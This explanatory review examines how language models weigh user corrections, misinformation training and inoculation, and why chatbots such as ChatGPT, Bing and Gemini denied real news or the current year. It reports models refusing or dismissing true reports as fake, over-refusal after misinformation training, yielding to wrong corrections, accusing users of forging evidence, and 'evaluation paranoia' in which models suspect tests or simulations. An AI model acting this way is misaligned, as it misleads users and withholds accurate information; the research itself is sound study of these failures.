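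Instructions mostly made models less willing to change their answers, whether the user was right or wrong. Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only when an argument or fact held up on re-examination. When users claimed authority, Llama then accepted 11% of wrong corrections, down from 97%, but also only 38% of right ones, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna likewise accepted fewer of both and became no better at telling them apart.

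References to sources, which matter most for news, made five of the seven models more likely to give way and four worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The user cited a real textbook when right and an invented one when wrong, so a model that recognised the real titles could have improved. But the models could not look inside the books, just as a model without a search tool cannot check a user's claim that a newspaper has confirmed an event.

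The models did far better when a trusted channel supplied the fact they needed. In a second experiment, they acted as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven never made the change without valid verification, whatever the user said, and made it for at least 98% of verified users. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which had given in to nearly everyone on exam questions. Once it had a reliable signal and a rule for using it, it could tell almost perfectly which users' requests to accept.

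When a model cannot check a claim, its behaviour seems to depend on how it was trained to treat that kind of claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) pushed eight models towards predetermined answers over several turns, with reasoning turned off. On hard logic puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle and in 3.5% when they could. The researchers also tested two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted the wrong answer on any hard puzzle. But the user was always wrong on these puzzles, so the result does not show whether the reasoning models would still have accepted a correction.

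The highest and lowest endorsement rates were both for claims that nobody could check. Models endorsed a user's personal choice in 77% of conversations, but an exact value for an unknowable quantity in only 8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to training that forbids made-up facts but has no rule about personal choices. A model without search also cannot check a report of an event after its training cutoff. Whether or not the event took place, the model will tend to go along with the user if it handles the report like a puzzle too hard to solve, and to refuse if it handles the report like an invented statistic.

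### Less weight for pressure, more for evidence

Balanced persuasion training improved both behaviours by retraining the model, but one method has improved both without retraining. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) adjusted the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word affects what the model writes next. They first asked the model to quote the parts of a prompt that were user pressure and the parts that were relevant information. While the model answered, they reduced its attention to the pressure and increased its attention to the information.

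If some words receive a share s of the model's attention, multiplying their weight by λ changes the share to

s′ = λs / [1 + (λ − 1)s]

He and colleagues used a λ of 0.3 for pressure, which would reduce the share of attention on a set of words from 20% to about 7%. The model can still use the user's claim but gives it less weight. Removing the claim altogether made Qwen3.5-9B less accurate when the user was right.

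The tests used questions that the model had answered correctly, adding a user's wrong claim, a passage supporting a different answer, or both. After the change, Qwen3.5-9B followed the user's wrong claim in 6.0% of cases, down from 24.5%, and followed the passage in 60.2%, up from 50.5%. Older methods had shown the familiar trade-off on the same questions. One, which rewrites the prompt to filter out irrelevant or biasing text, lowered the rate of following the wrong claim to 9.3% but also lowered the rate of following the passage to 31.3%. Another, which strengthens the influence of context, raised the rate of following the wrong claim to 42.6%. The new method improved the balance in all five models that He and colleagues tried.

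These tests resemble surprising news more closely than most tests do, because the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. Even with the method, the model failed to follow the passage in about 40% of cases. But the passages were false. Most were encyclopedia text in which an earlier research team had replaced the correct answer with another, or short notes supporting a wrong option. The model scored well by following them, so the method could make a model follow a forged news report as readily as a genuine one.

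The method also depends on cleanly separating pressure from information, but a user can combine them in one sentence, such as "You're wrong, Reuters says he was captured this morning." If the model treats the whole sentence as pressure, it will reduce its attention to the only evidence it has.

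## Does teaching the marks of conspiracy claims breed doubt about true ones?

A model that cannot check a claim can still examine its wording. Many false stories with different facts persuade in the same ways, using frightening details, talk of a cover-up or an expert nobody can trace. A model that recognised these signs might spot a hoax about an event after its training cutoff, where knowing about older hoaxes would not help.

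Psychologists developed this idea for people and called it inoculation. As with a vaccine, people receive a weakened dose of misinformation, with an explanation of the trick behind it, and should then resist misinformation they meet later. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short inoculation videos for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). Each taught a common manipulation technique instead of refuting a particular claim.

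The method's weakness is that true news can carry the same signs. An accurate report of a secret raid or a deadly epidemic is frightening, and it often relies on statements from officials the reader cannot question. Under Bayes' rule, a sign counts against a claim only if it is more common in false claims than in true ones.

Suppose that fear, secrecy and appeals to authority each appear half as often in true news as in false, which gives each sign a likelihood ratio of 0.5. A model that applies all three ratios to a claim with a 50% chance of being true will lower that probability to 11%. That could be far too low. True reports of raids and epidemics may be as frightening as false ones, which would bring the ratio for fear close to 1. The signs also tend to occur together, so the second and third add less evidence than the first.

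Guo and colleagues measured how common such signs are in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed in 51 languages. GPT-4o labelled the persuasion tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted the labels into 48 strategies and 13 broader groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, appeals to fear in 30% and conspiracy theories in 5.5%. Conspiracy theories, fear and fabricated information occurred together more often than by chance, and conspiracy theories and fear did so in all 15 of the most common languages. Because the fact-checkers had rated 76% of the claims false and 4% true, these figures give a rough idea of how common the signs are in false claims, but not of how often ordinary true news appeals to fear or authority.

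### Games that lowered belief in true news

In the online game *Bad News*, the player poses as a producer of fake news and tries to gather followers without losing credibility. The player practises six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. People have played the game more than a million times. A shorter game, *Go Viral!*, which the World Health Organization supports, covers three techniques common in COVID-19 misinformation.

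Researchers tested the games by asking players to rate news items before and after playing, but some researchers paid little attention to the true items. One experiment used 18 false items and three true ones, and the published paper left out the ratings of the true ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, obtained the ratings from five such papers and analysed them again. They measured discernment by AUC. For the general leaning towards "true" or "false", they used a measure called B″D. If a person accepts a share p of the true items and a share q of the false ones, then

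B″D = [(1 − p)(1 − q) − pq] ÷ [(1 − p)(1 − q) + pq]

The result is 0 for a person with no leaning and approaches 1 for a person who rejects nearly everything. The invented model in the first section that grew more suspicious after training would score −0.71 before training and +0.51 after it. The table gives some of the results for people.

| Game and participants | AUC before | AUC after | B″D before | B″D after |
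|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 13,564 visitors to the game | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 96 people | 0.73 | 0.75 | +0.07 | +0.24 |
| Tetris, 102 people in the same experiment | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 58 people | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | +0.14 |
| Tetris, 60 people in the same experiment | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 1,771 visitors to the game | 0.89 | 0.90 | +0.03 | +0.13 |

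As the first section mentioned, the games mostly made people more suspicious without improving their discernment. The largest group was a partial exception, as its AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But the standardised effect was only 0.17, compared with 0.40 for the shift in B″D, and this survey had five news items and no control group. The suspicion may also fade, since in one experiment it was no longer detectable nine weeks later.

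Four teams of students at the University of Victoria then repeated one of the original experiments with more true items. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) report in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* that *Bad News* lowered the 180 players' belief in false tweets by a standardised 0.58 and their belief in true tweets by 0.51. Their ability to tell true tweets from false ones, measured by AUC, did not change. One of the four teams found a larger drop for false tweets than for true ones (0.64 against 0.36), so the result may depend on which tweets the researchers choose.

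Simpler measures can also make people doubt true claims. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines. Guo and colleagues cite an evaluation by Hoes and colleagues (2024) in which fact-checks and media-literacy tips both increased scepticism.

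The main reply came from researchers who work on inoculation. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes them as finding no shift in response bias. This evidence is much broader than five papers on two games. But Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, who helped to make the inoculation videos, are among the meta-analysis's authors, which gives some extra weight to outside tests like the one in Victoria. The dispute remains open, though both sides measure belief in true items as well as false ones and treat a gain in discernment as the proper test.

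### A briefing for language models

Guo and colleagues tested whether language models could learn the signs without coming to distrust true claims. The main test used GPT-4o-mini, with the 40 true and 240 false claims that the first section described. The model rated each claim from 1 to 7 after one of five briefings:

- no briefing at all;
- an accuracy prompt, which asked whether the claim was accurate to the best of the model's knowledge;
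- the signs, meaning the 13 groups of strategies, how common each is and which ones go together;
- a reminder that a persuasion strategy does not show that a claim is false;
- a full briefing, which combined the signs with the reminder.

Under the two briefings that taught the signs, the model also had to name the strategies in a claim before rating it.

The full briefing raised GPT-4o-mini's average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered its rating of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63. AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.81. If the briefing had only made the model more skeptical, both ratings would have fallen.

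Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares the two models, counting only the false claims for which each reported no factual basis (108 for GPT-4o-mini and 105 for Gemini).

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini, true | GPT-4o-mini, false | GPT-4o-mini, AUC | Gemini, true | Gemini, false | Gemini, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 3.75 | 0.60 | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.68 |
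| Accuracy prompt | 3.89 | 3.65 | 0.59 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 0.70 |
| Reminder only | 4.19 | 3.78 | 0.63 | 5.45 | 4.17 | 0.74 |
| Signs only | 4.20 | 2.90 | 0.77 | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.60 |
| Signs and reminder | 4.69 | 3.03 | 0.78 | 5.40 | 3.44 | 0.81 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the signs alone produced nearly all of the improvement in AUC. Adding the reminder raised the model's ratings of true claims by about half a point and its ratings of false claims slightly, so the reminder mainly made the model rate claims as more credible.

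The signs had a quite different effect on Gemini, lowering its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 without changing its rating of false claims. AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.60, so Gemini also became worse at telling true claims from false ones. With the reminder added, its ratings of true claims rose above their original level and its ratings of false claims fell by almost a point.

Gemini may have had trouble partly because some of the 13 groups of signs, such as fabricating information and hiding it, are not really features of wording. A reader cannot tell from a sentence alone that someone made it up, so a model that labels a claim's strategy as fabrication has already classified the claim as false.

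The version of the reminder for language models also stated that true reports cite real experts and describe events that stir strong feelings. It instructed the model to judge a claim's plausibility separately from its style, and to reserve scepticism for claims "that are both strategy-laden AND factually implausible." This is sensible for most claims, but a true report of an astonishing event could meet both conditions. The report may be full of fear and secrecy, and it will look implausible to a model whose knowledge ends before the event.

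### Plain truths and colourful falsehoods

These results probably overstate how well the briefing would work on real news, because the true and false claims differed in style. GPT-4o wrote the false claims, and for 192 of the 240, Guo and colleagues gave it a list of persuasion strategies to use. The evaluator then learned to recognise those strategies from the briefing, which drew on the same research as the list.

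The true claims were mostly plain statements of fact from official sources, news outlets and Wikipedia, such as that the theme of the 2024 World Economic Forum meeting was "Rebuilding Trust" and that property crime in the United States fell by 8.1% in 2024. A few were about dramatic events, such as the Bangladeshi prime minister's flight to India by helicopter, but were worded flatly. Guo and colleagues matched the two sets for length, with medians of 17 and 19 words, but not for style. A model could therefore do well by believing plain sentences and doubting colourful ones. The experiment included no set of true claims with the marks of a conspiracy theory, so it could not show whether the briefing makes models doubt startling news that is true.

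Gemini's drop in belief is more worrying in this light because it occurred with true claims that contained little to prompt suspicion. However, Gemini's training data runs to January 2025 and most of the events took place in 2024, so the drop does not concern news after the cutoff.

The confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty. After the full briefing, GPT-4o-mini's gap between ratings of true and false claims has a 95% confidence interval of 2.03 to 2.09, but this reflects variation among 50 people the model simulated. All of them rated the same 40 true claims about eight events, and other events might have produced different results.

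In a further test, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims with varying amounts of help from the list of strategies. The help made the claims more convincing to GPT-4o-mini when it had no briefing, raising its average rating from 2.68 to 2.94. The full briefing lowered ratings by 0.60 on average, which more than cancelled this increase. Every claim in this test was false, so the test could not measure discernment.

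Both models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. A briefing is also only an instruction, and it works only while it is in the prompt. To train the same lesson into a model, a developer would need training examples that pair true claims bearing the marks of misinformation with answers that accept them. Appending a reminder would not be enough.

### The same briefing for people

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues gave versions of the five briefings to 749 American adults. Each person rated 20 claims from the same collection, seven of them true. The researchers had registered their main tests in advance.

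Average belief in the true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 under all five briefings. The data ruled out a drop of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation, even among people who learned the signs without the reminder. This is much better than in Victoria, where *Bad News* had lowered belief in true tweets by half a standard deviation.

The full briefing did not clearly improve people's discernment. Their ratings of true and false claims differed by 2.28 points, compared with 2.05 for people without a briefing, and the improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39 after correction for multiple tests). AUC, another measure of discernment, rose from 0.76 to 0.80 (p = 0.047), but that result is fragile because the p-value was 0.20 when three ineligible participants were included.

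The briefing seemed to help more with unfamiliar topics, where it widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 points on familiar topics. This is encouraging for recent news, which is almost always unfamiliar. However, people rated their familiarity after reading the briefing. More people also dropped out when the briefing taught the signs (15%, compared with 8% in the other groups), so those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

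The reminder can't explain why this briefing didn't reduce belief in true claims when the game did, since people who never saw the reminder also kept their belief. The wording of the claims is a likelier explanation. Someone looking for fear and secrecy won't find them in a claim about the theme of a conference.

### Vaccinating the model itself

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) extends the vaccine analogy from people to model training. It proposes "model immunization", in which a developer fine-tunes a model on a small "dose" of false claims mixed into ordinary training data. Each claim is labeled as false and paired with a correction from fact-checkers. The aim is to teach the model what misinformation sounds like, so that it also rejects false claims it hasn't seen in training.

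They tested the method on four small open-weight models, using 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science mixed with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so that the false claims made up 5% of the data. The models' average rejection rate on 200 new false claims rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Their average accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, while their scores on the broad exam MMLU fell by only half a point.

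None of these tests measured belief in true claims, so the higher rejection rate could come from general suspicion alone. TruthfulQA partly addresses this because its questions have true answers, but they are about popular errors, so a model can usually be right by denying the error. MMLU's exam questions do not require a model to accept or reject a report.

The training data are a reason for concern because all the claims in the dose were false. The truthful examples came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. A model could fit this mixture by rejecting anything that looks like a claim and answering anything that looks like a reading exercise. A similar mixture led Wang and colleagues' model to dispute every sound question about cancer. Raza and colleagues describe their method as "training response behavior rather than true–false classification".

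Raza and colleagues also trained a model on health misinformation alone. It rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. They suggest that the model had learned patterns common to misinformation on many subjects. But a model that had become suspicious of claims in general would also reject false claims about other subjects. Only testing the model on true claims about politics and science could distinguish the two explanations.

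The listed patterns could easily match true news. One is the hedged assertion, such as "It has been reported that." Careful journalists use similar wording for news they have not yet confirmed. Another is the false presupposition, such as "When did the government admit the cover-up?" That question is reasonable when a government has admitted a cover-up.

Raza and colleagues warn that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, a problem they call over-refusal. They leave the question of how much immunisation is too much to future work. A fairly simple experiment could begin to answer it. It would add true claims to both the training data and the test, including frightening ones and ones about real cover-ups, and report how often the model accepts false claims and how often it rejects true ones.

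### Doubt about a whole kind of news

A story can also look suspicious because of the kind of journalism it is. In 2009 the celebrity site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* uses this example to introduce its test of whether models distrust true stories of this type. Two of the four models it tested did. The table shows how often each model called legitimate articles fake when it had no search tool or information about the publisher.

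| Model | Entertainment stories called fake | Hard news called fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.2 called about one in eight legitimate hard news stories fake, so its errors were not confined to gossip. The low rates for Claude and Gemini show that a model need not reject this much real news, but they don't show that these two models have better discernment, because the study measured detection of fake stories only for DeepSeek. DeepSeek caught 51.3% of fake entertainment stories, which, together with its 17.5% rate of wrongful rejections, gives a d′ of about 1.0.

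The models' explanations for 85 of their errors suggest what went wrong. In 29 cases, the explanation was mainly that nobody could verify a claim about someone's private life, and in 21 the model treated entertainment journalism as unreliable in general. Six cases showed both patterns, and 29 showed neither. A single analyst sorted them, so the proportions are rough. The first pattern resembles that of the premise checkers, which rejected assumptions they couldn't verify. A model without a search tool could reject reports of any event after its training cutoff for the same reason.

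A reminder worked less well for GPT-5.2 than it had for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When reminded that celebrity news can often be verified through public records and official statements, GPT-5.2 corrected two of its 33 wrongful rejections but misjudged eight stories it had previously judged correctly. When asked to act as an expert fact-checker of entertainment news, it corrected three wrongful rejections and made seven new errors.

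The expert prompt seemed to do much better with DeepSeek, where it corrected 77 of 155 wrongful rejections and left the detection rate for fake stories about the same, at 53.9%. But when the study repeated the original prompt on 249 stories that DeepSeek had called fake, the model reversed its answer on 94 of them, so some of the 77 corrections may also be chance reversals. The study also tested the expert prompt on only those true stories that DeepSeek had previously misjudged, so it could not count true stories that the prompt might newly cause the model to reject.

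The study doesn't show whether any particular training caused these doubts. Its articles are also several years old, so the models' training data may have covered the events. With recent news, the models would have less information to counter any general distrust of this kind of story.

### Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories

This problem is most acute for a chatbot built to debunk conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a language model talk with people about a conspiracy theory each of them believed and respond with evidence about that belief. The conversations produced a lasting reduction in belief in the theories. In a table comparing defences against misinformation, Guo and colleagues list the effect of such conversations on belief in true content as "not reported".

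A fair test would include people who believe in conspiracies that really happened, and the choice of conspiracies would matter a good deal. A chatbot should agree that Watergate took place because its training data covers it, so success there would show that the chatbot uses the knowledge it has. A conspiracy that journalists uncovered after the training cutoff would be much harder. The chatbot would have no record of it and would be under instructions to change the user's mind, and the user's account would sound like the theories the chatbot was built to refute.

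The model could also pass this kind of error on to users. Guo and colleagues cite DeVerna and colleagues (2024), who found that fact-checks from a language model can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. A debunking chatbot has several turns to make its case, and if it mistook a true belief for a false one, it would use the same skill to talk a well-informed user out of it.

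## Is this training why chatbots have denied real news?

When ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Maduro, it also listed possible reasons someone might believe the capture had happened. These included "sensational headlines", "social media misinformation" and people confusing sanctions or criminal charges with military action. Gary Marcus quotes them in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, from a test by Wired editor Brian Barrett. The chatbot of the search company Perplexity told Barrett that any sensational claims he was seeing probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

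The wording of these replies suggests training against misinformation (resistance training, for short), but only weakly, because a model can pick it up elsewhere. The web is full of articles that debunk a rumour and then explain how it started, so a model that begins with "That didn't happen" may go on to explain the supposed rumour because such articles do. Better evidence comes from looking at when models deny news and what makes them stop.

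### Gemini's fake articles and Bing's wrong year

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it denied that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of the model, reprints his account. When Karpathy showed Gemini articles and images from 2025, it insisted that they were all fake, accused him of making them with AI, and listed the "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. He later noticed that he had left the search tool off. With search on, Gemini looked up the news and accepted the date. It also apologised for having doubted him, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025).

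Chatbots were denying real news well before 2025. In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the conversation. The chatbot said the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022, but it also correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot changed the year to 2022. When the user said their phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone might have a virus.

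Microsoft responded that it expected mistakes during a preview, according to *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023). Fortune (2023) mentions other users who also found that Bing failed basic questions about the current year and described future events in the past tense.

Karpathy and the Bing user were arguing about the date, while Barrett asked about an event. The two kinds of error are closely related, because a model that has the year wrong will treat any report from a later year as a mistake, a prediction or a fake.

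### Five explanations

At least five things could make a chatbot deny real news. The table shows what one would expect to see if each were the cause.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model states its ignorance as a denial | It denies dull events as readily as startling ones, and believes a report once it sees one |
| The chatbot did not start a search | The same model answers correctly when it does search |
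| The model suspects a test | Its reasoning mentions tricks or simulations, and even search results may not convince it |
| The model copied the habit from example answers | Different example answers remove the disbelief, even with the same base model and the same prompts |
| Resistance training went too far | More of this training produces more denials, especially of startling news |

Several of these could be true at once. Let q be the chance that a chatbot answers a question about a recent event without searching. Let r be the chance that it denies the event when it has not searched, and r′ the chance that it does so when it has. Then

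chance of denial = q·r + (1 − q)·r′

A failure to search raises q, while ignorance, suspicion and training mainly affect r and r′. Suppose a chatbot skips the search 10% of the time (q), and denies the event in 80% of those cases (r) but only 1% of the others (r′). It will then deny the event 8.9% of the time overall. Halving either q or r reduces this to about 5%. So even if a search would have prevented a denial, training may still have contributed to it.

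### A search that did not start

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University repeated Barrett's question to ChatGPT on 5 January 2026, two days after the raid, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Wired had called the original denial "expected behavior" for a model whose training cutoff was September 2024. CJR objects that an old cutoff should produce the same outdated answer every time, and that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. It concludes that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

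Chatbots do not search for every question, because searching is slow and expensive. An automated routing system selects which questions trigger a search. Companies do not disclose how these systems work. A router could easily classify a question about the president of Venezuela as not needing a search, since the answer had been the same for more than a decade.

The Tow Center's result has other possible explanations, though. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the failure and found that OpenAI had apparently already fixed it. A fix for this one story would explain the correct answer on 5 January but wouldn't tell us much about how ChatGPT handles other news. A search would also have found far more coverage by then. However, in an article last updated on 5 January, Republic World (2026) put the same questions about Maduro to four chatbots and found that most were accurate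 but ChatGPT was still confused.

Whichever explanation is right, ChatGPT gave both answers within a few days, and its resistance training had presumably not changed in between, so that training alone cannot have caused the denial. It may still have affected what ChatGPT said when it had no search results, and perhaps whether it searched, since a model may be less likely to look up a claim it treats as false.

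Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, gave a different reason for its failure, telling Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system used less computing power on the question and so may have answered from old data. If so, excessive suspicion did contribute to the denial, but it came from the system that sorts incoming questions, so changing the language model's training might not have helped.

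Search makes recent news much easier for chatbots. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models with web search over 14 days, using questions about the same day's news. Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7% correctly, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o Mini 69.0%. But the questions were multiple-choice, which gave the models little opportunity to reply that an event never happened, so the study does not measure how often chatbots deny news outright.

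### Ignorance stated as fact

Marcus blames the Maduro denial on the basic design of language models, which he calls "inevitably stuck in the past". This explains the content of the answer, since Maduro was still president in text from before the raid.

A model's lack of information about an event does not explain why it would confidently deny that the event happened. The model can reply that it has no information, and *LLMLagBench* found that some models nearly always do. The study also suggests that stronger training to follow instructions can make a model more persistent in declining to answer.

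Gemini 3 Pro was at the other extreme on a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports that when the model did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time rather than declining to answer. GPT-5.1 did so 51% of the time and Claude 4.5 Haiku 26%. A model that so rarely declines to answer will often deny events it has no record of, even if nobody has trained it to be suspicious of misinformation.

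Still, ignorance can't be the whole explanation. When Karpathy gave Gemini the information it lacked, it argued that the information was fake. Bing had the right date but abandoned it to defend what it had said about the film.

### Suspicion of a trick or a test

Gemini said Karpathy was trying to fool it with the articles he showed it. Once a model assumes this, more articles from the same person will hardly help, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose the model assigns a 2% probability to it really being 2025, and otherwise believes that the user is playing a trick. An honest user could show it an article from 2025 every time, and a trickster could produce a convincing one nine times out of ten. Each article then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so five of them raise the probability from 2% to only 3.3%.

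Search results are stronger evidence than articles the user supplies if the model believes that the user cannot tamper with the search tool. If a trickster could fake the results only one time in 1,000, a single search would raise the same 2% to about 95%. This fits Karpathy's experience, in which one search convinced the model and his articles did not.

But a model might suspect that its whole environment is artificial, perhaps because a developer is testing it. It would then expect the search results to be artificial too, so searching would not settle the matter. There is some sign of this. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* mentions a user who said that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of his coding sessions and sometimes doubted web search results too. The review calls this "evaluation paranoia" and describes it as a plausible cause of many of the model's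 confusions.

Models other than Gemini have held similar mistaken beliefs about subjects other than news. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that real people were simulated. They also note that some models say they are in a simulation even during ordinary use.

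However, a model can have the date wrong without suspecting anyone. In April 2025, a user of Gemini 2.5 noticed that its reasoning described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to a badly set clock on his computer. He recounts in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that when he asked about this, the model apologised and then said that 3 April 2025 was about a year away. The exchange involves no test or trick. The model may start with the wrong date and then produce whatever explanation fits the conversation, such as a faulty clock, a virus or a dishonest user.

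If a habit of suspecting tests came from reinforcement learning, in which models practise on many test-like tasks, a version of Gemini without that stage should have less of it. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had no post-training and gave them only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Their results were very close to those of the released models on a range of safety tests, including one of how often a model seemed aware that it was being tested. This suggests that any such habit in Gemini comes from the example answers, though the researchers caution that the findings may not hold for other developers' models.

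### Swapping the answers and keeping the questions

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, investigated why deleting bad examples from fine-tuning data so often fails to remove bad behaviour. One of the behaviours it studied was date disbelief. The researchers used 800 requests asking models to summarise documents dated 2026, and another language model judged whether each response expressed doubt that it was really 2026. The judge considered both the answer and the reasoning before it, so the score includes doubts that a user would never see.

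Gemini 3 Flash tended to deny real news after its usual fine-tuning, but Olmo 3, an open model with its own fine-tuning data, did not. The two differ in their base models, their fine-tuning prompts and the answers to those prompts, and any of these might have caused the difference.

To find out which, the researchers picked 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's data and collected several sets of answers to them. One set came from Olmo's data and was written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others. The researchers then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set, so that only the answers differed between runs.

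The version of Gemini 3 Flash trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers doubted the date. The habit did not persist in the versions trained on answers from Olmo, Kimi or GLM. All these versions began with the same knowledge and training cutoff, so ignorance of 2026 cannot explain the difference between them. A failure to search cannot explain it either, because each document was already in the prompt.

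Next, the researchers mixed the two sets, using Gemini's answers for a random share of the prompts and Olmo's for the rest. Date disbelief rose smoothly as Gemini's share grew, which suggests that many examples each contributed a little.

The 734 prompts, out of 10,000, for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date determined the rate of disbelief, as the table shows. If every prompt mattered equally, changing the answers to these 7.3% would move the rate only about 7% of the way from one level to the other.

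| The 734 prompts with dates | The other 9,266 prompts | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present, almost as before |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Absent, almost as before |

The third row is surprising because deleting Gemini's answers about dates did almost nothing, while replacing them removed the disbelief. Replacement gives the model hundreds of examples of an assistant that treats dates normally. With deletion, the model has no examples on the subject and seems to respond in whatever way best fits the rest of Gemini's answers. Google DeepMind suggests that those answers may contain milder versions of the same doubt or imply a kind of assistant that would also doubt the date. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. In either case, a developer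 who wants to remove the habit should add good examples as well as remove the bad ones.

The researchers tried the same swaps on other groups of prompts. In 2,327 cases, one of the two answers mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. If Gemini 3 Flash had learned to doubt the date by learning to suspect tests, swapping these answers should have had a large effect. It had no more effect than expected from the number of prompts. The same was true of 540 answers involving role-play and 210 involving a refusal. This is fairly good evidence that the habit did not pass from one model to the other mainly through suspicion of tests, though such suspicion could still make the disbelief worse in a real conversation.

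The researchers also repeatedly told Gemini that it was wrong and measured how much negative emotion it expressed. This reaction fell when they changed the prompts and barely depended on who had written the answers, whereas date disbelief depended heavily on the answers. So, at least in Gemini, doubting the date is not just another symptom of responding badly to contradiction. However, the study measured distress rather than stubbornness, since it did not track whether the model changed its answer.

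Other developers' models may have the same problem to some degree. In a quick test, a commenter on Google DeepMind's post found date disbelief in two of Google's open Gemma models, but not much more than in a Qwen model from Alibaba.

### Resistance training is still untested

The swap experiment shows that Gemini learned to disbelieve the date from example answers in post-training, but it doesn't show that training to resist misinformation was the cause. None of the groups of prompts consisted of false-premise questions or of users objecting to a correct answer. The closest group was refusals, but declining a request is quite different from telling a user that an event never took place.

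The experiment also traces the habit back only one step. Gemini 3 Flash can learn it from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which doubted the date even more often, but nobody has shown where Gemini 3.1 Pro got it. An earlier model may have learned to challenge false premises, started challenging unfamiliar dates too, and passed this on through its answers. Resistance training would then be the original cause, even if no example in the later data resembled it. The habit could equally have begun with a model that treated the last year in its training data as the present.

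The chatbots' known behaviour gives little support to the idea that general firmness towards users causes denials. The review that reprints Karpathy's story, which has "no spine" in its title, criticises Gemini 3 Pro for being too ready to flatter users and reverse itself. Gemini 3 Pro also pushed back on fewer than half of the nonsensical questions in BullshitBench. Claude models lead that ranking, yet Marcus notes that Claude handled the news about Maduro correctly. If firmness were the main cause, one would expect Claude to be more prone to denial than Gemini. But this compares only a few products in different situations, and Karpathy's Gemini had no search tool.

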